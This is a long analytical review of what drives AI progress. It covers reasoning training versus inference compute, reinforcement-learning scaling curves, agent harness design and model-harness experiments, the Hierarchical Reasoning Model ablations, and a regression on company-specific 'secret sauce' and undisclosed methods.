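|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, level 5 | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| Mock AIME | 4 | 45 | 92% |

Ord concludes that most of the improvement came from inference compute. The straight line can't continue forever, since no score exceeds 100%, but he reached the same conclusion with a curve. If Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had a better base model, the true gain at a fixed number of tokens would be even smaller.

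One objection is that training makes the extra tokens useful. Ord accepts this, writing that reinforcement learning teaches the model to use reasoning up to 30 times as long. But his calculation adds the training first and the tokens second, so it attributes to the tokens all of the gain that comes from combining the two.

On MATH, the training alone adds 6 points and both changes together add 34. Nobody has measured what the older model would gain from 30 times as many tokens. If that gain is *x* points, the Shapley decomposition gives:

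- Training: 20 − *x*/2 points
- More tokens: 14 + *x*/2 points

If the older model would gain nothing, training gets 59% of the credit instead of Ord's 18%, so the answer depends heavily on the missing measurement. In Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues' planning tests, prompts that made models write much more brought no clear gain, which suggests *x* may be small.

Ord's split is more useful for working out costs. A developer pays for the training once but pays for the extra tokens every time someone uses the model. On the MATH questions, a user would pay about 30 times as much per answer to gain the last 28 points. This extra cost may not be permanent, because developers can train later models on the long solutions. DeepSeek improved several smaller models this way, using R1's 800,000 examples.

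A model can use more tokens without becoming less efficient. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that larger tasks take more tokens, just as they take a person more hours. If a model moves from one-hour tasks at $1 to ten-hour tasks at $10, its cost per task rises tenfold but stays the same relative to human wages. Redwood Research suspects that most progress during 2025 was of this kind, although its charts use invented data. The argument doesn't apply to Ord's figures, since both models answered the same questions.

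### How performance grows with each kind of compute

Two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, reproduced in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, show that accuracy on AIME rose with the compute used for reinforcement learning and with the compute used for each answer. Both charts have logarithmic compute axes, so each equal gain in accuracy required multiplying the compute again.

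Reinforcement learning used little compute at first. R1-Zero took about 101,000 GPU-hours, or roughly $200,000 at rental prices. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, put this at 3.75% of the compute for pretraining. A developer could therefore increase reinforcement learning compute tenfold while adding only about a third to the total. According to Khatri and colleagues, OpenAI increased it more than tenfold from o1 to its successor, o3.

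Their own experiments took over 400,000 GPU-hours. They found that the share of problems a model solves, R, follows an S-shaped curve:

R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, and A is the ceiling on the score. C_mid is the compute that gives half of the possible gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. With B = 1, training achieves 91% of the possible gain at ten times C_mid and 99% at a hundred times. In the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

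Most of the design choices they tested changed how fast a model approached the ceiling, but a few raised the ceiling itself. One was using more precise arithmetic in the network's last layer, which raised the fitted ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Precision matters here because separate programs generate the attempts and update the model, and rounding differences make them compute slightly different probabilities for the same token.

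This case fits awkwardly with the working definition of a conceptual advance. If the ceilings are real, no amount of compute would get the old version to 0.61, yet most people would call the change a bug fix. The ceilings also apply to only one model and one set of problems, and a larger model reached a higher ceiling.

Predictions are less reliable on other kinds of problems. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, fitted similar curves and found that the curves' accuracy depended on the training problems and the area tested.

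Inference compute has had limits too. Tillman argues that the first reasoning models probably gained little from reasoning for longer than they had in training. He cites an experiment on AIME problems in which a small model trained to reason for up to 24,000 tokens levelled off at about 30% when allowed to use more. Researchers trained another version to work in chunks, deleting most of its earlier reasoning after each chunk. That version kept improving up to 128,000 tokens, where it scored about 35%.

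Tillman thinks that leading developers mastered something similar around the end of 2025, but his evidence is indirect because they don't publish how much compute they use per training task. If he is right, o1's method made only part of the range of inference compute useful, and extending that range took a further change in method. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, also sees some reason to think that new models reach scores that were almost impossible for earlier ones at any level of spending.

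### New abilities or better use of old ones?

If the base model could already solve the problems, pretraining supplied the ability and reinforcement learning only made it dependable. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested whether it could by giving models many attempts and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

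The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them as attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9% more problems than the trained version at 128 attempts. Yue and colleagues read the base model's solutions to 25 problems that it rarely solved and found valid reasoning for 24, so lucky guesses don't explain the result. They conclude that the training makes correct solutions more frequent but doesn't create new ones, whereas distillation from a stronger model can.

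Later work found exceptions. Cheng and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model only on mathematics and tested it on BoxNet, a planning puzzle about moving boxes to their targets. Success on the first attempt rose from 3.8% to 9.9%, and success within 1,024 attempts rose from 34% to 51%. This is direct evidence that reinforcement learning on checkable answers can improve planning in a task outside the training data. But on most of their mathematics tests, they saw the same narrowing as Yue and colleagues.

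They also compared the strategies that the two models used on 240 questions. The trained model used fewer strategies per question (2.66 against 3.24), but 12.7% of its answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 attempts at the same question. Sixteen attempts are too few to show that the base model would never use those strategies. In their mathematical model, training can widen the range of solved problems just by making rare strategies more common.

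The total number of solved problems can also hide new successes. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems during training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. Training only on the hardest problems reduced these losses enough for the trained model to beat its base model on difficult benchmarks when each had 256 attempts per problem.

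Studies of the models' internal workings also reach different conclusions. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that could not be detected early in training but were clearly present by the end. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) found that training changed a model's outputs but not its internal representation of arithmetic errors. Both findings could be correct, since the studies examined different things.

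The distinction matters less for long tasks. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that reinforcement learning improves simple skills, which lets a model build complex solutions it could not produce before. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the base model gets each one right half the time. It completes the plan about once in a million attempts, so 1,024 attempts give it only a 0.1% chance of success. If training raises the success rate per step to 90%, the model completes the plan 12% of the time. In practice, it has gained the ability to carry out the plan, even though it has learned no new step.

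### A distinct answer or an evasion?

Experiments can test the description of reasoning training as "an idea that opened a new use for compute", though someone could also use it simply to avoid choosing between the two causes. If the description is right, longer reasoning should help little without the training, the training should help little if reasoning stays at its old length, and the two together should help a lot.

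Ord's figures support two parts of the claim. On MATH, training at the old length added 6 points, and training combined with longer reasoning added 34. Without the training, the benefit of extra compute depends on how someone uses it. A base model seems to gain little from writing a longer answer, but Yue and colleagues' results show that it gains a great deal from making hundreds of attempts if a program can pick out the correct one. With such a checker, reasoning training mainly saves compute. In most everyday work there is no checker, so a user can't tell which of the hundreds of attempts is right, and the training makes possible what extra compute alone does not.

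The claim also changes what progress to expect. A pure efficiency gain would have raised performance once at a given compute budget. If compute alone had been responsible, older models would have improved just as much with larger budgets. If the idea and compute work together, developers can keep improving models by using more compute for reinforcement learning and longer reasoning, without another new idea, until they approach a ceiling like those Khatri and colleagues measured.

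Reasoning training therefore meets the working definition of a conceptual advance because it changed how performance grows with inference compute, even though its parts were old. The Transformer also opened a new use for compute, and Sutton's essay implies that the most valuable ideas generally do, so reasoning training is not a special category. Calling it a new way to use compute becomes evasive when people don't say how large the joint effect is, on which tasks, and over what range of compute.

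## Does executive control come from the model or from the software around it?

When an AI system works on a task for hours, the software around the model, called the harness, selects the text the model receives at each step, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and ends the run. The harness therefore performs part of executive control.

### The parts of a harness

The survey *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) covers planning, memory, tools, and a control loop in which an agent plans a change, carries it out and checks it before keeping it. Most of the examples below come from a programming harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues built for the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (2026).

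| Part | How it works | Executive function it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Goal list | The model writes a plan, and the harness shows it the current version at every step | Goal maintenance, planning |
| External memory | The harness saves old tool output outside the context window, and the model can ask for it back | Working memory |
| Context clean-up | As the window fills up, the harness cuts old tool output and then has the model summarise the oldest steps | Working memory |
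| Retries | The harness passes error messages to the model, and after five identical calls in a row it suggests a different approach | Cognitive flexibility |
| Checking | The harness blocks edits to files the model hasn't read, and looks for errors after each edit | Inhibitory control |
| Division of work | Several agents take different parts of a task, as in Carlini's compiler project | Planning |

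Most parts of the software around the model are simple programs. The one that detects when an agent is stuck, for example, just counts repeated calls. The model still has to write a sensible plan, a useful summary or a better second attempt.

### How MemoBrain manages working memory

Some harness parts are neural networks themselves. Qian, Cao and Liu (2026), in *MemoBrain*, trained a separate language model to manage the working memory of agents that search the web. It works alongside the agent as follows:

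1. When the agent finishes a step, such as a search, MemoBrain writes a short note of the question, the information used and the result.
2. It links the note to any earlier notes that the result depends on, so the notes form a graph.
3. When the agent's context window is nearly full, MemoBrain chooses which notes to shorten. *Folding* replaces a chain of notes about a settled question with one summary. *Flushing* cuts a failed or outdated step down to a brief record, so that the agent doesn't try it again.
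4. The harness rebuilds the agent's context from the shortened notes.

Suppose an agent reads five pages to find out where a scientist studied. Once it has the answer, folding can remove the five pages and keep only the name of the university.

MemoBrain learned to write notes by imitating a larger model, DeepSeek V3.2. It learned what to shorten from several sampled choices for the same set of notes, and was trained to prefer the ones after which the agent did better.

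A version with 8 billion parameters, tested with the model GLM-4.6 as the agent, raised the score on GAIA, a set of questions that require searching and using tools, from 63.1% to 71.8%. It also raised the score on WebWalkerQA, which tests finding information on websites, from 58.2% to 66.5%. An agent already trained for long research tasks gained only 1.4 points on WebWalkerQA. On the hardest GAIA questions, GLM-4.6 went from 33.3% to 50%, but every score at that level is a multiple of one twelfth, so the gain was probably only two questions out of 12.

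The agent's model was the same in each comparison, so the gains came from the harness. But MemoBrain also adds a second model, which brings extra compute and knowledge from a stronger teacher. A much simpler method might achieve most of the same gain. Fan and colleagues found that four ways of cleaning up the context led to similar success rates on programming tasks. Letting models retrieve deleted text changed success by less than half a point on average, and most models rarely retrieved any.

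### Crossing several models with several harnesses

To separate the two causes, an experimenter runs every model in every harness, much as Fichte and colleagues ran old and new solvers on both computers. With repeated runs, each score is a sum of five parts:

score = overall average + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run-to-run variation

The interaction is the amount a particular pair of model and software gains or loses beyond their two separate effects. For each part except the average, the sum of its squared values over all the runs is its share of the variation in scores.

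In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran five open models in five harnesses (the software around the model), three times each, on 107 medical tasks, including calculating risk scores and finding facts in long patient records. The model accounted for 58% of the variation in results, the harness for 12%, the interaction between them for 12%, and chance differences between runs for 18%. In the record searches, the harness and the interaction together accounted for 40%. In the tasks meant to test planning, success was so rare that chance accounted for more of the variation than the model did.

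Public leaderboards contain many more runs, but they rarely include the same model in several harnesses. Bulut (2026), in *Model or Scaffold?*, analysed 166 runs of SWE-bench Verified, a test of 500 real faults in open-source Python programs. At first the harness seemed to account for 38% of the variation in ability. However, 93 of the 111 models appeared in only one harness, so the effects of model and harness could not be separated. In the 35 runs where models and harnesses overlapped, the harness share fell to 14%. Bulut repeated the analysis on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of tasks in a computer terminal, where models and harnesses overlap much more.

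| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run-to-run variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Bulut, SWE-bench Verified (35 runs) | 81% | 14% | 5% | Included in interaction |
| Bulut, Terminal-Bench 2.0 (143 runs) | 88% | 8% | 4% | Included in interaction |

The SWE-bench figures are rough, and the interval for the harness share runs from 2% to 39%. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the model explains 2.7% of the variation and the harness 0.3%. Both figures are small because the analysis also counts differences between tasks, but the model's share is again several times larger. The harness had more effect on cost. The model Kimi K3 used twice as many tokens per solved task in one harness as in another.

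How much variation the model or the harness explains depends on which systems the analyst compares, so it doesn't measure how much each contributed to progress. Bulut's SWE-bench data cover nearly three years of submissions, and the models improved so much in that time that any difference between harnesses looks small. For a single model, the harness can matter a great deal. In *PolyWorkBench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 succeeded on 92.3% of tasks in Anthropic's harness, Claude Code, and on 69.8% in OpenAI's Codex, while GLM-5.1 varied by less than a point across harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites a case where Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of programming tasks in one harness and 34% in another. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports a 27-point swing for GPT-4o, but that was only four tasks out of 15.

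Companies may fit their models and harnesses to each other, which could explain Claude's high score in Claude Code. But this can't explain all the results, because GPT-5.5 did best in Hermes, an independent harness.

The harness seems to affect mainly whether the agent finishes a task. Wang and colleagues compared how often agents gave any answer in two of the four groups of medical tasks. For the same model, this rate differed by up to 54 percentage points between harnesses. On the questions that an agent answered in every harness, its scores usually differed by only 2 to 6 points.

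Fan and colleagues' results show how much the two causes can depend on each other. The table gives success rates on SWE-bench Verified for a small and a large model from the same family, with and without context clean-up.

| | 32,000-token window, no clean-up | 32,000-token window, clean-up | 128,000-token window, no clean-up | 128,000-token window, clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-3 30B | 9.4% | 21.2% | 24.8% | 25.2% |
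| Nemotron-3 550B | 6.4% | 55.6% | 59.8% | 65.8% |

In the small window, the larger model alone loses 3 points, clean-up alone adds about 12, and the two together add 46. A Shapley decomposition attributes about 30 of those points to clean-up and 16 to the model. In the large window, with the same models and clean-up method, it attributes 38 of 41 points to the model. The longer window takes more memory and compute, but it removed most of the need for clean-up.

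The goal list raised the 30B model's success from 13.6% to 25.2%, largely because the model had often stopped before editing any file. The 550B model almost never stopped that early. With the list, its success fell slightly, from 67.8% to 65.8%, and its costs fell by 30%. The larger model evidently kept track of its goal without the list, so this part of executive control seems to move from the harness into the model as models improve.

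Factors other than model size also matter. In Wang and colleagues' browser tasks, removing the goal list cut GPT-OSS-120B's success rate from 18% to about zero and made its typical run much shorter. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B-A3B did equally well with and without the list. Differences in the two models' training may explain this.

### Tests borrowed from psychology

*CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) also gave 54 open models text versions of 13 psychological tests. Some measure executive functions, while others cover abilities such as long-term memory and social reasoning. One was the Stroop test of inhibitory control, where the model must name a colour label and ignore a colour word. When the word and the label conflicted, the models' accuracy fell from 92.6% to 55.5%, while people's fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%. The models often answered with the word instead of the label.

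*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) found a similar weakness. Models usually beat human norms on tests of working memory. In people, a better memory score tends to go with better results on other executive tasks, but in the models it did not.

Executive functions may not form a natural group in language models. Hou and colleagues sorted their tests into groups such as working memory and cognitive control, then tried to predict a model's score on one test from its scores on others in the same group. Their predictions were no more accurate than those made using random groups. The models were fairly small, though, and 51 of the 54 answered without written reasoning. A leading reasoning model could do much better.

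Tests of a bare model also leave out the harness. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (Ye, 2026) adapts a classic test of cognitive flexibility in which people sort cards by a rule that changes without warning. Agents in the Hermes harness handled scheduling requests with three groups of tools that did the same job. Only one group worked reliably at a time, and in most runs the reliable group changed without notice several times over 90 turns.

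Ye measured the share of calls that went to the reliable group after each change and multiplied these shares to get a score. An agent that sent half its calls to the reliable group after each of two changes would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Ye then added an instruction to reuse the tool that last worked and to switch groups after a failure.

| Model | Score with the usual prompt | Score with the added instruction |
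|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.14 | 0.86 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.38 | 0.74 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 0.13 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 0.25 | 0.32 |

GPT-5.5 came third with the usual prompt and first with the new one, which told it which strategy the test rewarded. Its score with the usual prompt was low because it called several groups at once, which lowers the score but usually gets the job done. When the reliable group changed to one that had never worked before, GPT-5.5 still completed 87% of the turns, compared with 39% for Gemini. The two weakest models barely improved with the same new prompt, so the better scores required both the prompt and a model able to follow it.

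### METR's time horizons

In November 2026, METR updated its estimates of the time horizon, the length of task that a system completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities needed for AI research are improving rapidly and getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the time horizon doubled every four months in METR's original estimates. For the update, METR added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer, and found that some abilities are still improving exponentially.

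Systems were weaker on tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A time horizon measures a model together with its harness, though people usually quote it as a property of the model. A bare model can't open a file, run a program or react to an error message, so it can't attempt most of these tasks. The estimate can also change when the model stays the same. When METR (2026) introduced new tasks and new evaluation software in January, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%. Because both changed at once, these figures don't show how much of the difference was due to the tasks and how much to the software.

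METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that performance drops substantially when work is scored on its overall quality instead of by an algorithm. Better harnesses have probably helped lengthen time horizons, but given the crossed experiments, they are unlikely to be the main cause of such fast growth. A direct test would be to run early-2025 models in late-2026 harnesses.

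### The Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Executive control could also come from the design of the network itself. *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025) presents a brain-inspired network with two connected modules, a slow one that plans and a fast one that works out the details. The Singapore laboratory Sapient trained it on only about 1,000 examples. It has 27 million parameters, far fewer than a typical language model has, yet it solved hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes. It also scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that require inferring a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid.

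ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzles, tested HRM on hidden tasks, where it scored 32%, still impressive for its size. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* reports what happened when the team changed one part at a time.

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Replace the planner and worker with an ordinary Transformer of the same size | Within about 5 points of the original |
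| Let the network revise its answer once instead of never | 13 points higher |
| Allow eight passes over the answer instead of one | Twice as high |
| Train only on the puzzles used in the evaluation, without 560 others | 31% instead of 41% |
| Make 30 altered copies of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Within 4% of the best score |

The hierarchy therefore contributed little. Most of the gain came from a loop around the network, which feeds each draft answer back in to be improved. The loop mattered most during training. A network trained with up to 16 passes did over 15 points better than one trained with a single pass, even when both were tested with one pass. Some of the hierarchy's remaining 5-point advantage may come from compute, since the original network used more than the Transformer did.

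Later work supports this explanation. *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) removed the hierarchy but kept the repeated refinement, and its single network of 7 million parameters reached 45% on ARC-AGI-1. *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five designs. The designs that repeatedly updated their own state kept improving over 16 steps, with or without a hierarchy, while the others did not improve.

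*Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that almost 11 points of the smaller network's score came from a vote among 1,000 outputs, which is extra inference compute. The network also depended on a label identifying each puzzle. So does Sapient's network, which can't attempt a puzzle whose label was not in its training data. A general planner would not need to train on each new problem before solving it.

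Sapient's results were largely real, but its explanation for them was mostly wrong. When a developer credits a new architecture for its results, the most useful test is to replace the new part with an ordinary one while keeping the model size, compute, data and training the same. ARC Prize could do this because Sapient had published its code. Outsiders can't do it for a closed model, so the developer's explanation may be the only one available.

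Park (2026), in *Position*, argues more broadly that long-term planning needs an explicit memory like the one the human hippocampus supports, and that statistical learning alone can't produce it. The external memory that Fan and colleagues tested made no difference to success, which is slight evidence against this. But most of their programming tasks fit into a large context window, and Park means a much richer kind of memory than a store of old tool output.

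### Testing models or whole systems

Burnell and colleagues give other reasons for testing whole systems besides developers' secrecy. They say that the parts of a system may be hard to separate, that a test of the model alone would not represent what people use, and that the human brain also consists of connected modules. These are good reasons if the aim is to find out what a system can do.

Testing a model together with the software around it makes it harder to find out why the system can do a task. If the system can search the web, a test of its memory for historical events becomes a test of how well it searches. If a company releases a new model and new software around it at the same time, a higher score could come from either or both.

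Testing every model in one standard harness solves part of this problem. Terminal-Bench tested many models in a reference harness called Terminus 2. Bulut estimated the strength of 25 models from their runs in other harnesses, and the estimates correlated at 0.95 with the models' ability in Terminus 2. A standard harness can therefore rank models fairly well, but measuring what a new harness adds requires running older models in it too.

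Even a complete set of crossed runs can mislead if a model has learned to rely on particular tools. When Fan and colleagues removed the small Nemotron model's file and search tools and left it only a plain command line, it kept calling the missing tools, which ended 66% of its Terminal-Bench runs. The drop in its score measures how poorly the new harness suited the model's training and is little evidence of the harness's quality. The large Nemotron model did better with the plain command line than with the full set of tools.

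## Do leading developers have undisclosed methods?

An *undisclosed method* is a technique that a developer uses but has not described publicly. The leading developers have some, since OpenAI sold access to o1 for months before any outsider published a way to train such a model. It is harder to find out how much these methods matter compared with the companies' greater computing power.

### Searching 809 models for a "secret sauce"

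Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for the answer in public data on 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared each model's training compute with its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge and reasoning. In simplified form, they fitted this equation:

ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + period + company + remainder

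Here y is the score, corrected for guessing, and C is training compute. The left side is the score in log-odds, which have no upper limit. Ten times more compute adds 0.79 to the log-odds, enough to raise a score from 50% to 69%. The period effect is the same for all models released at about the same time, so it captures methods that spread across the field. The company effect, the "secret sauce", is the same for all of one developer's models. The remainder is specific to the individual model.

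Dividing an effect by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result gives the equivalent compute factor. The period effect for the latest models is 0.69, so the factor is 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5. A developer using early-2023 methods would therefore have needed about 7.5 times as much compute to match a late-2024 model.

The table shows what changed between the best model of the first period and the best of the last. It also compares two small models that both scored just over 15%.

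| Change in log-odds due to | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Methods shared across the field | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Company | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0 |
| Total (from unrounded figures) | +2.5 | +0.1 |

The best models' score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, and compute accounts for more than the whole improvement. Mertens and colleagues also calculate shares for each model separately and conclude that compute explains 80–90% of performance at the frontier. These shares are harder to interpret than the changes in the table because they depend on the amount of compute used as the starting point. For the small models, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, with shared and company-specific methods contributing about equally.

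The company effects look large. The table below gives some of them as compute factors relative to small developers, with ranges calculated from the paper's standard errors. A factor below 1 would mean the company is less efficient than a small developer.

| Developer | Compute factor | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 61 | 40 to 90 |
| Microsoft | 60 | 40 to 100 |
| xAI | 13 | 0.2 to 950 |
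| OpenAI | 10 | 0.2 to 550 |
| Anthropic | 9 | 0.2 to 390 |
| Google | 6 | 2 to 19 |
| DeepSeek | 2.3 | 0.6 to 8 |

The good evidence for undisclosed methods comes mainly from Nvidia and Microsoft. For OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, the three companies people most often suspect of having secrets, the data are compatible with anything from no advantage to an enormous one.

The ranges are so wide because these companies' models use far more compute than those of small developers. Suppose a model has a thousand times the compute of a typical small developer's model. If each tenfold increase in compute truly adds 0.6 log-odds instead of 0.79, which is within one standard error, then almost 0.6 log-odds must be attributed to the company instead of to compute. At the original slope, that equals a more than fivefold increase in compute. An analyst can't separate a company's skill from its size if no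 small company has similar models and the large company releases no small ones.

A second regression, on the 61 larger models from major developers, avoids part of this problem. In it, the three closed companies have the highest company effects, and OpenAI's advantage over DeepSeek is about fourfold. Undisclosed methods could plausibly explain an advantage of that size, but the estimate depends on outsiders' guesses about OpenAI's compute.

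Even the 7.5-fold shared gain is uncertain. All of it had appeared by the middle period, from late 2023 to mid-2024, and the estimate for the last period is no higher. Among the 122 models from major developers, the gain is only about 2.2-fold, and the data are consistent with no gain.

### What a company effect can contain

Mertens and colleagues count fine-tuning, good datasets, teacher models and excellent engineering as part of the "secret sauce", so a high company effect does not necessarily mean that the company has had a new idea.

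The two highest effects illustrate this. Microsoft trained its best-known models of the period, the Phi series, largely on textbook-like text that larger OpenAI models had written. Nvidia made Minitron 4B, the small model in the first table, by cutting down a model with 15 billion parameters and training what remained on the larger model's outputs. Both companies published these methods.

Minitron 4B also shows how distillation distorts the count. Mertens and colleagues calculate compute by the usual rule of thumb, which gives about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP for Minitron's own training on 94 billion tokens. The same rule gives about 7 × 10²³ FLOP for the 15-billion-parameter model it came from, more than five times the compute of Flan-UL2, the older model in the comparison. The 50-fold saving in compute is therefore available only to a company that already has the larger model.

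Models from the same company also differ greatly in how efficiently they use compute. After allowing for compute, date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile gets 41 times as much out of its compute as one at the 10th. On the hardest level of the mathematics benchmark MATH, the gap is 186-fold. A company's teams presumably have access to much the same secrets, so most of this spread must come from something else, such as specialisation or fine-tuning for the test.

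The spread could still come partly from undisclosed methods. The company effect is one fixed number for the whole period, so it captures only lasting advantages. If a developer discovered a method in 2024 and used it in its next model, the gain would appear in that model's remainder, mixed with the effects of everything else peculiar to the model. This makes the regression poorly suited to detecting a new hidden method. It also has fewer than 809 independent cases, because most of the models are versions of only 211 base models.

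Mertens and colleagues left out ten reasoning models, including o1, because their data don't cover the compute used while a model reasons. They report that progress at the frontier depends less on scale when the ten are included, though scale remains the largest factor. The exclusion is a considerable limitation here, since o1 is the clearest known case of a leading developer using an important method it had not published. The sample also ends in March 2025, before most of the growth in reasoning models. Applying the same compute formula to the models of 2026 would miss their reinforcement learning as well as their inference compute.

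MMLU-Pro also doesn't test planning, since its multiple-choice questions never require a model to hold a goal over hundreds of steps. On the mathematics problems, the shared gain rises to 11-fold and company effects matter somewhat more, perhaps because some developers trained specifically for mathematics. Planning could resemble mathematics in this respect, but the data don't cover planning.

### How hidden compute can look like a hidden idea

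In the power law E = A × C^(−α), a model's error E depends on the compute C and on A, which a better method can lower. An outsider who sees only the error can't tell whether the developer lowered A with a better method or raised C with more chips. If α is 0.05 and the error falls by 10%, the developer could have used about eight times as much compute with the old method, lowered A by 10% with the same compute, or done some of each.

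If outsiders underestimate how much compute a developer used, they will credit the difference in performance to a secret method. OpenAI's company effect is equivalent to about ten times more compute, so if its models used ten times the compute that outsiders assume, that could explain the whole apparent advantage.

Outsiders can just as easily mistake an undisclosed method for compute, because they sometimes infer a model's size from its performance or price. If the developer has found a more efficient method, they will conclude that the model is very large and overestimate its compute. They will then find that compute explains nearly everything, because they assumed this when estimating the compute.

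The compute estimate for GPT-4.5 may be too high. For the largest closed models, Mertens and colleagues use figures from the website LifeArchitect.ai, which they describe as very uncertain. Their figure for GPT-4.5 is about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. The model effect of −1.3 in the first table means that GPT-4.5 did much worse than its compute would predict. The model may have been inefficient, but if the estimate were ten times too high, compute's contribution would fall from 2.9 to 2.1 and the model effect would shrink from −1.3 to −0.5, with the rest of the equation unchanged.

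Mertens and colleagues repeated the analysis without these estimates. The best recent model is then DeepSeek-V3, and compute is still the largest contributor, at 1.5 log-odds. The exact shares in this check are doubtful, because the listed contributions add up to 1.2 while the two scores imply a rise of 1.8. The check also removes the guesswork by dropping the large closed models, which are the most likely to contain undisclosed methods.

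Companies could settle much of this question by publishing how much computing power they used for each model. Ritchie, Ortiz-Ospina and Bachler (2026), in *AI leaders say they want transparency*, argue that governments should require this, and point out that companies already track the figure.

### What OpenAI's perplexity figures leave out

In November 2026, OpenAI published a set of internal measurements. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that he wants developers to adopt perplexity as a common measure of progress and to base shared safety standards on it. He acknowledges that the figures give competitors a clearer view of where OpenAI stands. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomes their publication as rare openness from a closed laboratory.

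*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports a sharp change in how fast perplexity has fallen across 13 models since GPT-3.5. After pretraining, the models were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since February 2026, which is seven times as fast.

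Perplexity alone can't show what changed at OpenAI. The acceleration could have come from a new training method, a much larger cluster, or better data, especially data that resembles the code in the test. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a commenter who thinks that gains in compute efficiency are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. The commenter gives no figures, and an outsider would need the training compute of each model on the chart to test the claim.

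Perplexity also doesn't capture anything that happens after pretraining, including the reasoning training that OpenAI kept secret in 2024. *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by Ivanov, estimates the size of this omission for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Among reasoning models with equally good base models, scores on Epoch AI's combined scale of benchmarks rose 52% as fast as the best open-weight scores did overall (95% interval 35% to 75%), so about half of the progress came from outside pretraining. Ivanov isn't sure the result carries over to closed models, but if it does, a company could disclose everything about its pretraining and still hide the source of about half its gains.

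### What developers publish

Leading AI companies used to publish much more. The news site Semafor reported in February 2024 that they had attracted academics partly by promising to let them keep publishing, but were now asking employees to keep their advances secret and in some cases to stop publishing papers.

Google DeepMind later made this a formal policy. Nolan (2026), in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent*, cites an April 2025 *Financial Times* report that the company had introduced a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive papers about generative AI, to keep competitors from benefiting. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to publishing. The length of the embargo roughly indicates how long the company thinks a lead from an idea is worth protecting, though the review can also block a paper altogether.

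OpenAI publishes few papers. The Emerging Technology Observatory, which tracks companies' AI research, counts 166 articles by OpenAI researchers between 2015 and 2025. That puts OpenAI 70th among the companies tracked, and its output had a growth rate of −11% over a period starting in 2020. Yet its articles are the most cited on average, at more than 1,300 citations each. A count of articles misses some disclosures, such as the perplexity figures OpenAI released in a post on its website.

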